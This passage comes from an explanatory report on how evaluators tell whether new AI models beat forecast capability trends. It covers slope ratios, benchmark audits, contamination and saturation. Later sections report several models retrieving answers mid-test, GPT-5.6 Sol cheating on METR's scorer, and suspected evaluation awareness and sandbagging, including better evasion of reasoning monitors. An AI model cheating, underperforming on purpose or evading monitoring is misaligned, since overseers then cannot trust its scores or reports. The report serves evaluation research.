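The largest ratio, 4.28, has the weakest support. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line runs through two models released two months apart, so an error in either score has a large effect on the slope. Suppose the true pace never changed from 15 points a year and scores scattered around the line by 1.5 points. A slope through two models two months apart would still be at least double the old pace about one time in eight. With four models over six months, as in the last row, that would almost never happen. The ratio of 2.00 from four models is therefore better evidence of a change,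 even though it is smaller.

All three ratios include Mythos Preview, so they are not independent evidence of acceleration. The slope before the break rises only from 14.8 to 15.7 as the breakpoint moves later and the earlier line includes more models. Models before Mythos Preview showed little sign of acceleration, and most of the bend comes from its score.

To test how fragile the result was, Anthropic recalculated the ratio after removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also ran a walk-forward analysis, refitting the whole index at each past release date with only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. Anthropic concluded that the trend bent upwards with Mythos Preview, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method. It did not know whether later models would continue the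 faster pace.

Mythos Preview may have been a one-off jump. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers a fluke or an unusually large training run more likely than faster research. One very large increase in training computation brings forward progress that would have come later, and the developer may not be able to repeat the increase. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation because it falls almost exactly on the old trend line. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes this as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger.

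### Choices made before the calculation

Anthropic used the last three models before the new one as its breakpoints. An analyst who instead tries every possible breakpoint and reports the largest ratio will find an apparent acceleration in many series that have none, because some stretch of any noisy record is steeper than the rest. The usual test for a difference between two slopes does not account for this search.

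A simulation can test whether searching for a breakpoint would by itself produce a ratio as large as the one observed. The analyst creates a thousand artificial histories in which the pace never changes, with the same release dates and scatter as the real one, then searches each for the breakpoint with the largest ratio. If the largest ratio in the real data exceeds 95 per cent of those in the artificial histories, the search alone is an unlikely explanation. A simpler method is to fix the breakpoint before the new model has a score.

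Another choice is which models to count. Anthropic's trend includes only models that set a new record among its own, each at its best setting. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both came out after Mythos Preview and scored below it, so neither affects the slope ratio. Anthropic left its published ratios unchanged after testing Opus 4.8. This is reasonable for tracking the most capable system a company has built, but it means that only another record could change the ratio, so a run of models on the old trend line could not bring it down.

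It also matters whose models the line runs through. *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview 5 to 7 months ahead of the line through Anthropic's models, but only one or two months ahead of the line through the best models from all developers. The second comparison needed a score on Epoch AI's public index, which Epoch had not published at the time, so the blog's analysis estimated one in three ways:

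- Using only benchmarks in Epoch's index gave a score of 160.35, about one month ahead, with a range from 1 month behind to 3.7 months ahead.
- Replacing one questionable software benchmark with a better one and adding a few others gave 161.5, two months ahead, with a range from 0.3 to 4.5.
- Converting Anthropic's own index values to Epoch's scale gave 161, or 1.6 months ahead, with a range from 1 month behind to 4 months ahead.

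Both comparisons can be right, because a developer that has fallen behind and then catches up will beat its own trend without moving the industry's. Todd notes that Anthropic had been lagging on Epoch's index, and Epoch AI's scores for November 2025 are consistent with this, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0. The two indices may also give weight to different skills. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch's owes more to mathematics. A company forecasting its next model should use its own trend, while a government that wants to know whether the whole field has sped up should use the trend through all developers' best models.

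The choice of scale alone can make a gain exceed the forecast. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that graphs of the ECI and of time horizons are essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis. A steady rise on the index corresponds to repeated doubling of the horizon, say from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the first three horizons in hours will expect about 5.3 for the fourth, but the actual value is 8. On a logarithmic scale, the fourth value lies exactly on the line. Neither scale is the true one, so the forecaster has to state which scale the forecast uses, and backtests should show that past progress was close to a straight line on that scale.

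### Many tests at once

Developers usually compare a new model with its predecessors on dozens of benchmarks. Suppose an evaluator has 40, each with its own prediction interval, and raises an alarm when a score falls in the upper 2.5 per cent of the expected range. If nothing unusual has happened and the benchmarks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The expected number of false alarms is one, whether or not benchmark scores are correlated. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the chance of at least one false alarm but makes several more likely when any occur.

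Repeated testing over time causes the same problem. An evaluator who applies the same rule to one benchmark across ten successive releases has about a 22 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

The standard correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 40 benchmarks, a 2.5 per cent rate of false alarms becomes 0.0625 per cent for each benchmark, which raises the alarm threshold from about 2 standard errors above the forecast to about 3.2. This keeps false alarms rare but misses many real gains confined to one field. Alternatively, the evaluator can base the decision on one measure chosen in advance, such as an overall index, and treat surprises on individual benchmarks as reasons to retest.

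It also helps to count how many benchmark scores exceed the upper limits of their forecasts. If 40 benchmarks were independent, five or more would do so by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. Because they are not independent, the evaluator should compare the count with how many scores from earlier versions would have exceeded their limits under the same rule.

How far ahead of the trend Mythos Preview appears depends on which benchmark is reported. In the Point Estimate analysis, it matched the trend on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. It was about 1.2 months ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and about three months ahead on the software test SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Verified it was ten months ahead, partly because earlier models had made almost no progress there for nearly a year.

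### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

The slope ratio fits and evaluates its lines on the same data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well each candidate curve predicts models that were not used to fit it.

Epoch used four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon, an index it built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight shapes to each measure, including a single straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and non-reasoning models, and several smooth curves. The fastest-growing curve, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a particular date.

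Epoch backtested the shapes much as Pimpale and colleagues had their forecasting methods. It refitted the shapes each time it added a model to the data, and ranked them mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off. Fitting a bend to chance variation in the early data does not improve a shape's ranking, because later models will not follow that bend.

Epoch found strong evidence on three of the four measures (all except WeirdML V2) that progress had sped up compared with a single line fitted to data from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall on those three. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose roughly two to three times as fast. Several smooth accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate of growth.

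On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

Epoch tested some of the choices that affect a slope ratio by repeating its analysis with record-setting models only, with all the main numbered releases of three large developers, and with two versions of the data converted to daily values. One of the daily versions fills in the values between records, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four analyses. Epoch also checked whether dropping a single model, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which shape ranked first.

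The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. The winning description also depends on hindsight, because nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before the first ones appeared. A forecaster using the best available method in early 2024 would still have been surprised.

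In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for the date of the change. The best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast in the most recent two years as in the two before, with growth speeding up by 90 per cent in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. These are slope ratios of 1.9 and 1.4, in the terms used for Mythos Preview.

The April date is inexact. It falls five months before the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although Epoch attributes the change partly to reasoning models. The scores before the break are also uncertain. Epoch gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, about 18 points wide, compared with 5 points for the later model o3. The early slope is the denominator of the ratio, so errors in old scores affect the size of an acceleration as much as errors in new ones.

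Still, the evidence for a change in 2024 is much stronger than that for another in 2026, because many models from several developers have followed the faster trend since then. The baseline for testing a 2026 model should therefore start after the 2024 change. If a single trend line included the slower earlier years, a model that only kept up the newer pace would appear to exceed the forecast.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was at hacking

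Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a leap in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. Estimates of its lead differ by a factor of about nine.

*How good is Mythos?* gives an estimate at the low end, based on comparing Mythos Preview with trend lines on public hacking tests. On CyberGym, where a model must write code that crashes a program through a known flaw, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent, almost exactly on trend, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8. Mythos Preview was also on trend in CTI-REALM, a Microsoft test of cyber defence. On the challenges set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, it appeared perhaps two months ahead, with wide uncertainty. The pooled estimate was 0.75 months ahead of trend for Mythos Preview and 1.36 months for GPT-5.5. The 90th percentile for Mythos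 Preview was 2.6 months.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is at the high end. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one scale using a modified version of its usual method. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

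Much of the disagreement arose because evaluators had tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview under the same name. The early one, an internal copy, was very close to GPT-5.5 in capability. The one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. According to Epoch, people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were not necessarily wrong, since some of their results came from the early copy.

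AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The early checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. That alone is weak evidence, because equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. In the sceptical analysis, the earlier lack of any success on Cooling Tower was evidence against a large jump.

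The two analyses also rely on different benchmarks. The Point Estimate analysis treats CyberGym as unsaturated and as the strongest evidence against a big jump, but Epoch suspects it is essentially saturated. About 5 per cent of its tasks describe the flaw too vaguely to identify, and leading models cause a crash in more than 95 per cent of cases when any flaw counts. If Epoch is right, the near-tie on CyberGym is weak evidence of which model is stronger. Epoch traces much of Mythos Preview's lead to AISI's network simulations and three tests of exploiting real flaws: ExploitBench, ExploitGym and Anthropic's own SCONE-Bench. Epoch notes that ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared only after the first comparisons.

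The pooling method also lowered the estimate. The blog's analysis took the median lead across benchmarks, which protects against one faulty test but can miss a large gain that appears on only a minority of them. Its uncertainty bands cover the fitted trend line but not the scatter of individual models, so they are closer to confidence intervals than to prediction intervals. A prediction interval would be wider in both directions, making it easier to reconcile the data with a true lead of several months, but also harder to rule out that such a lead was ordinary.

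AISI used a third approach in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which tracks the 80 per cent time horizon on hacking tasks. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

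The baseline looks fairly solid, since leaving out any one earlier model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. How far the new models exceed it is much less certain, because a test that a model nearly completes can show that the model beat the trend, but hardly by how much. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. It did so under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI kept low to make scores comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

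Mythos Preview made a smaller difference on the broader software tasks that METR uses. AISI calculates that adding the model shortens the doubling time of METR's 80 per cent horizon from 4.2 to 4.0 months.

The evidence suggests that the version that partners received had a real lead in writing exploits. Epoch's interval excludes zero, and AISI reached the same conclusion about direction with a different method, though the two share some data. The sceptical analysis showed that the early checkpoint was close to the trend on the tests then available, and that GPT-5.5 was about as good as that checkpoint. It could not show this for the April version, because AISI had not yet published that version's results. It is still unclear how unusual a seven-month lead is, because that depends on how far individual models normally stray from the trend line. GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the line, so either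 models often stray by several months or the line had come to underestimate the pace of progress.

Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws, so it had no suitable forecast to test. It looked instead at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so much of the rise may reflect greater effort to find flaws.

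Other evidence suggests that earlier systems were already good at finding flaws. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners had reportedly already checked. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges how serious a flaw is. To measure a gain in the ability to find flaws, evaluators would have to run older and newer models on the same code with the same budget.

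## False alarms and missed gains

A model can score above the prediction interval without having become more capable, and it can score inside the interval despite a real gain. Chance causes some false alarms, especially when evaluators check dozens of benchmarks at once. Other errors come from the test itself or from how the model behaves during it, and running more tasks of the same kind won't remove them.

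### Contamination

A model trained on a test question and its answer may reproduce the answer instead of working it out. The risk is highest for benchmarks built from public material. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software, and many developers train models on those projects' code, including the human-written fixes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company found contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the correct software version in which the parameter was introduced.

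OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much task-specific detail their answers revealed. For some tasks, all three could reproduce either the human-written fix or exact details of the task description.

Proof that a model saw some test tasks in training does not show how many points the exposure added. To estimate that, evaluators can compare results on public tasks with results on private ones, or on tasks written after the model's training data ended. They need to do this for both the old and new versions of the model, since the private tasks may be harder. Suppose the old version solves 60 per cent of the public tasks and 50 per cent of the private ones, and the new version solves 80 and 55 per cent. The gain is 20 points on public tasks and 5 on private ones, so exposure could account for as much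 as 15 points.

METR (2026) made a similar comparison for its time horizons. About 15 per cent of its tasks are public. Leaving them out generally changed a model's 50 per cent horizon by no more than 5 to 10 per cent, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, whose five research-engineering tasks are all public. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

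The drop could be a sign of contamination, or Opus 4.6 could just be good at optimising programs. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model also does particularly well on other tasks that involve optimising a program. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change an estimate. Evaluators can therefore use a gap between public and private results to decide which tasks to examine, but they still have to find out why the model did well on them.

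### Answers found during the test

A model can also look up the answer during the test. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, again uses real software projects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to the code.

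Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, relays an estimate of the effect from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and models that compete with Claude. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the history or the web in 63 per cent of its successful repairs. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

If these figures are right, the model retrieved the fix in about 55 per cent of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer do so. It could apparently have solved most of those tasks anyway. The share of suspicious successes therefore greatly overstates how much retrieval inflated the score, and measuring that inflation requires a rerun under closed conditions. Even the 14 points may be too high, because restricting the internet also removes legitimate help such as documentation.

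### Cheating on the scorer

Some models exploit the scoring. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

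The model's time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of rule makes as much difference as about a year and a half of progress.

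Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's capability if it could have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

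METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. This is reasonable for judging risk, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model beat the trend can't use the trend as evidence that it didn't.

To detect cheating, evaluators have to check what the model did as well as its score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before anyone changes a score. Evaluators can then close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks with both versions of the model.

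They should also report the cheating rate for each version. A new version that cheats more often can score lower under METR's usual rule even if it is more capable, so cheating can hide a gain as well as inflate one. METR believes the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks influence the cheating rate, so a change in either between versions could be mistaken for a change in the model.

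### Repaired tests and corrected formulas

Repairing a benchmark can raise a model's score without any change to the model. Suppose 80 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are impossible because their tests reject correct answers. A model that solves 380 of the other 420 scores 76 per cent. With the faulty tasks removed, the same model scores 90 per cent. An evaluator who compares a successor's score on the repaired benchmark with the old published score will see a gain of 14 points even if the successor is no better.

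Adding tasks can have a similar effect. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its time horizon estimates changed for models that had not changed. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and a small share to new evaluation software.

An error in a formula can even distort a trend. Until March 2026, the software that fitted METR's success curves included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50 per cent horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so the trend looked steeper than it was. According to METR, removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A forecaster who compared a new model's corrected horizon with a trend fitted to the old figures would have underestimated the model's gain.

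Evaluators can avoid these errors by rescoring earlier versions of the system whenever the tasks or the code change. If a version is no longer available, they can rescore its saved answers, but only if the change just removed tasks or corrected their marking.

### Tasks that reject correct answers

Faulty tasks hide gains as long as they remain in a benchmark. In the same investigation of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited 138 tasks, or 27.6 per cent of the total, that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4 per cent.

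In 49 of these tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The remaining 7 tasks had various other problems.

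A model that solved every task in the benchmark except these 82 would score 83.6 per cent. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months, which left it less than 3 points below that ceiling. An evaluator could have taken the slow rise as a sign that progress in programming was slowing. The ceiling is also lower than the 87 per cent that Pimpale and colleagues had forecast for the best harness in January 2026, so models could have missed that forecast without being weaker than expected.

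Faulty tests do not set a strict ceiling on scores, because a model that has memorized the original fix can still pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks, which shows how contamination can partly cancel the effect of faulty tasks, so a total score can look plausible even when it contains two large errors.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final judgement and classed 200 as broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI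 estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

If every broken task counted as a failure, the ceiling would be about 70 per cent, yet the best models had scored above 80. This is partly because some faults help the models, such as weak tests that can pass an incomplete repair. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the human reviewers most often chose weak tests as the main fault. Subtracting these from the 34.1 per cent still gives a ceiling of only about 75. Models may also have guessed what an unclear description left out, or remembered or copied the solution. A score above the ceiling implied by an audit is itself a reason to look for contamination.

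The first audit examined only tasks that a strong model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. Repairing only the faults that such an audit finds will raise scores. Evaluators who want an unbiased correction should review a random sample of both passes and failures, without knowing which version produced each answer, and then rescore both versions on the remaining tasks.

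### Saturation

Errors in a benchmark also determine where it saturates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 in 2023. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 per cent. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers honestly cannot score much above 93.

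When scores are near the maximum, a test can no longer show whether progress has sped up or slowed down. Suppose a model's ability has been rising by 1 unit per version on the item response theory scale and has now reached 3. The table gives the next version's expected score on an easy test (difficulty 0) and a hard one (difficulty 3) at three rates of progress.

| Pace from now on | Ability of the next version | Easy test | Hard test |
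|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 3.5 | 97% | 62% |
| Stays the same | 4 | 98% | 73% |
| Doubles | 5 | 99% | 88% |

On the 100-task easy test, the three cases differ by about one task each, which is about as much as the score typically varies by chance. On the hard test, they differ by 11 and 15 points. An evaluator with only the easy test would see scores level off in all three cases and might report a slowdown even if the pace had doubled.

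METR's time horizon has no maximum, but saturation makes it less precise. Once a model starts solving the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the upper part of its success curve precisely. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

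Results on very easy tasks can distort the estimate too. In one experiment, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve. The 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Without those failures, the fitted curve was much steeper and dropped to 50 per cent at a shorter task length. Several other reasonable curves also gave lower horizons than the standard one, by up to 35 per cent for recent models.

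In its February progress report, METR (2026) described its task suite as nearly saturated. In May it reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are that long.

The reading of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is weak evidence about the trend. Opus 4.6, which came out about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If the record horizon doubles every four months, Mythos Preview should have reached about 17 hours. A true horizon of 16 hours would be almost exactly on trend and one of 34 hours would be four months ahead, and the reading is compatible with both. Opus 4.6's horizon is also uncertain. If it was actually 7 hours, a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview would mean that progress had sped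 up, but if it was 20, Mythos Preview would be the weaker model.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In METR's analysis, about 80 per cent of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent.

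METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes additional tasks, some that would take people far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. This shows the models' present ability, but a test that every model fails can't show a gain until one passes. Partial marks for usefulness would make such a test more sensitive.

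### Weak elicitation

Evaluators can also miss a gain by giving the new version too few tokens or an unsuitable harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two sets of scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. Newer versions are often at a disadvantage because evaluators have had more time to adapt their harnesses to older ones.

METR reduces this risk by first trying each new model on a small set of development tasks. Staff use these to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability, then give the model six attempts at each task in a larger test set. Staff keep the two sets separate because adjusting the harness to the test tasks could raise the score on those tasks without showing any wider ability, and so cause a false alarm. After the runs, they check whether the model had enough tokens.

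Common signs of weak elicitation are many runs that end at a limit and a score that keeps rising when evaluators double the budget. Evaluators can raise the budget for both versions until neither improves, or report the whole curve of score against budget if that would be too expensive. Refusals are another sign, because a model that declines a task fails it even if it could have done it. Comparing the final model with a version that has fewer restrictions can show which failures were refusals. OpenAI gave METR access to a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as the final one, for its evaluation.

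### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, measured it in 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters by having them judge whether conversations came from evaluations or real use. Each model's score was its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random evaluation conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

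The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in model size added only about 0.07, and letting a model reason at length made no reliable difference.

Much of this apparent awareness was sensitivity to format. Benchmark questions often look different from ordinary requests, so Nayan and colleagues also used prompts that combined each format with each purpose. On these, the best model reached only 0.622. Another model, which had relied on format, fell from 0.676 on the conversations to 0.508, close to chance.

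The researchers also tested whether context changes behaviour by giving 35 models the same harmful requests with and without an added statement about the situation. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer lowered average compliance from 18.0 to 13.2 per cent, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2 per cent. Because the two effects are similar, it is hard to attribute the first to test awareness alone, and both statements may just make a model more careful. With harmless prompts that were identical in both conditions, the difference was close to zero, so noise in the software doesn't explain the effects.

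These experiments measured refusals and compliance, so they do not show that models score lower on capability tests when they recognise that they are being tested. But evaluators can use the same design to measure capability by presenting each task once as a test and once as ordinary work, with the same content and scoring, and comparing the success rates. A control with identical prompts shows how much the results vary when the framing stays the same. Nayan and colleagues recommend reporting the signed difference for each kind of cue, because some cues can raise a result and others can lower it.

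A single awareness score would be a poor substitute for this comparison. Among six measures of awareness and its effects, only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Internal signals were also often stronger than the models' answers suggested. Rewording one set of questions pushed a model's accuracy at telling evaluation from deployment below chance, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could still separate the two almost perfectly. A model that seems unable to recognise a test may therefore still have the information internally.

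### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging, or scoring below one's ability on purpose, is harder to establish, because a low score could also come from a lack of ability, weak elicitation or a refusal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, shows the difficulty. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Its scores on one group of biology tests fell slightly. The outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology, while another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses.

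Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model recognized that it was being evaluated and was less inclined to do well. More ordinary explanations also fit the pattern, since the evaluators used different tests and OpenAI had adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. The disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model held back.

It would strengthen the suspicion if a model fell short of its forecast only in dangerous subjects, or failed easy tasks while solving much harder ones of the same kind. A multiple-choice score well below chance would be stronger evidence. Random guessing on 100 questions with four options gives 25 right answers on average, and it gives 10 or fewer in less than one test in a thousand. A model that scores 10 probably has some information about the right answers, unless the answer key is wrong.

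Fine-tuning is a more active check. Evaluators briefly train both versions on the same small set of correct worked solutions, then test them on new tasks. If the new version improves far more than the old one, it may have had an ability that the first test missed. It may instead just learn faster, which Snell and colleagues' experiments did not rule out. The result therefore supports a higher estimate of what the model can do with little extra training, but it does not prove that the model underperformed on purpose.

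Reading the model's written reasoning can provide more direct evidence of intent, but finding nothing is weak reassurance. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests. METR took some comfort that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to detect and report. It would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that a traditional test before release can't settle the question because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

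### Errors and checks

| Error | Direction | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | False alarm | Compare both versions' gains on public tasks and on fresh or private ones |
| Answers found during the test | False alarm | Rerun with the project history and the web closed off |
| Cheating on the scorer | False alarm if it counts as success; can be a missed gain if it counts as failure | Review the runs, close the loophole, rerun, and report the result under each counting rule |
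| Repaired or enlarged test set | Either; a false alarm when the repair removes impossible tasks | Rescore both versions on the same tasks |
| Corrected scoring formula | Either | Recalculate the whole trend with the same code |
| Tests that reject correct answers | Missed gain | Have experts review failures, then rescore both versions |
| Tests that accept incomplete answers | False alarm | Have experts review passes too |
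| Saturation | Missed gain on percentage scores; either on time horizons | Add harder tasks and report a lower bound until they are ready |
| Weak elicitation | Missed gain | Try other harnesses and raise the budget for both versions until scores level off |
| Recognising the test | Either | Present the same tasks as a test and as ordinary work, with an identical-prompt control |
| Sandbagging | Missed gain | Look for inconsistent failures, fine-tune both versions on correct solutions, and compare outside evaluators' results |

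## Gains that appear after training has ended

After a developer releases a model, people keep finding ways to get more out of it. They write better prompts, connect new tools, pay for longer runs, store notes from one job for use in the next, and set many copies to work together. These methods don't change the model's weights, the parameter values that training produced. But they can raise its performance above an estimate made at release, because that estimate covers only the prompts, tools and budgets that the evaluators tried.

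### The compute-equivalent gain

A model's answer depends on both its weights and the input it receives while it works. If a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, the model writes down intermediate results and can build on them. It can use a calculator for arithmetic that it often gets wrong, and it can correct mistakes in its code if a program runs the code and returns the error messages.

These improvements show up on different tests, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the new technique. The calculation has four steps:

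1. Measure the score p of a model trained with computing budget C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same budget, with the technique.
3. Estimate the budget C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

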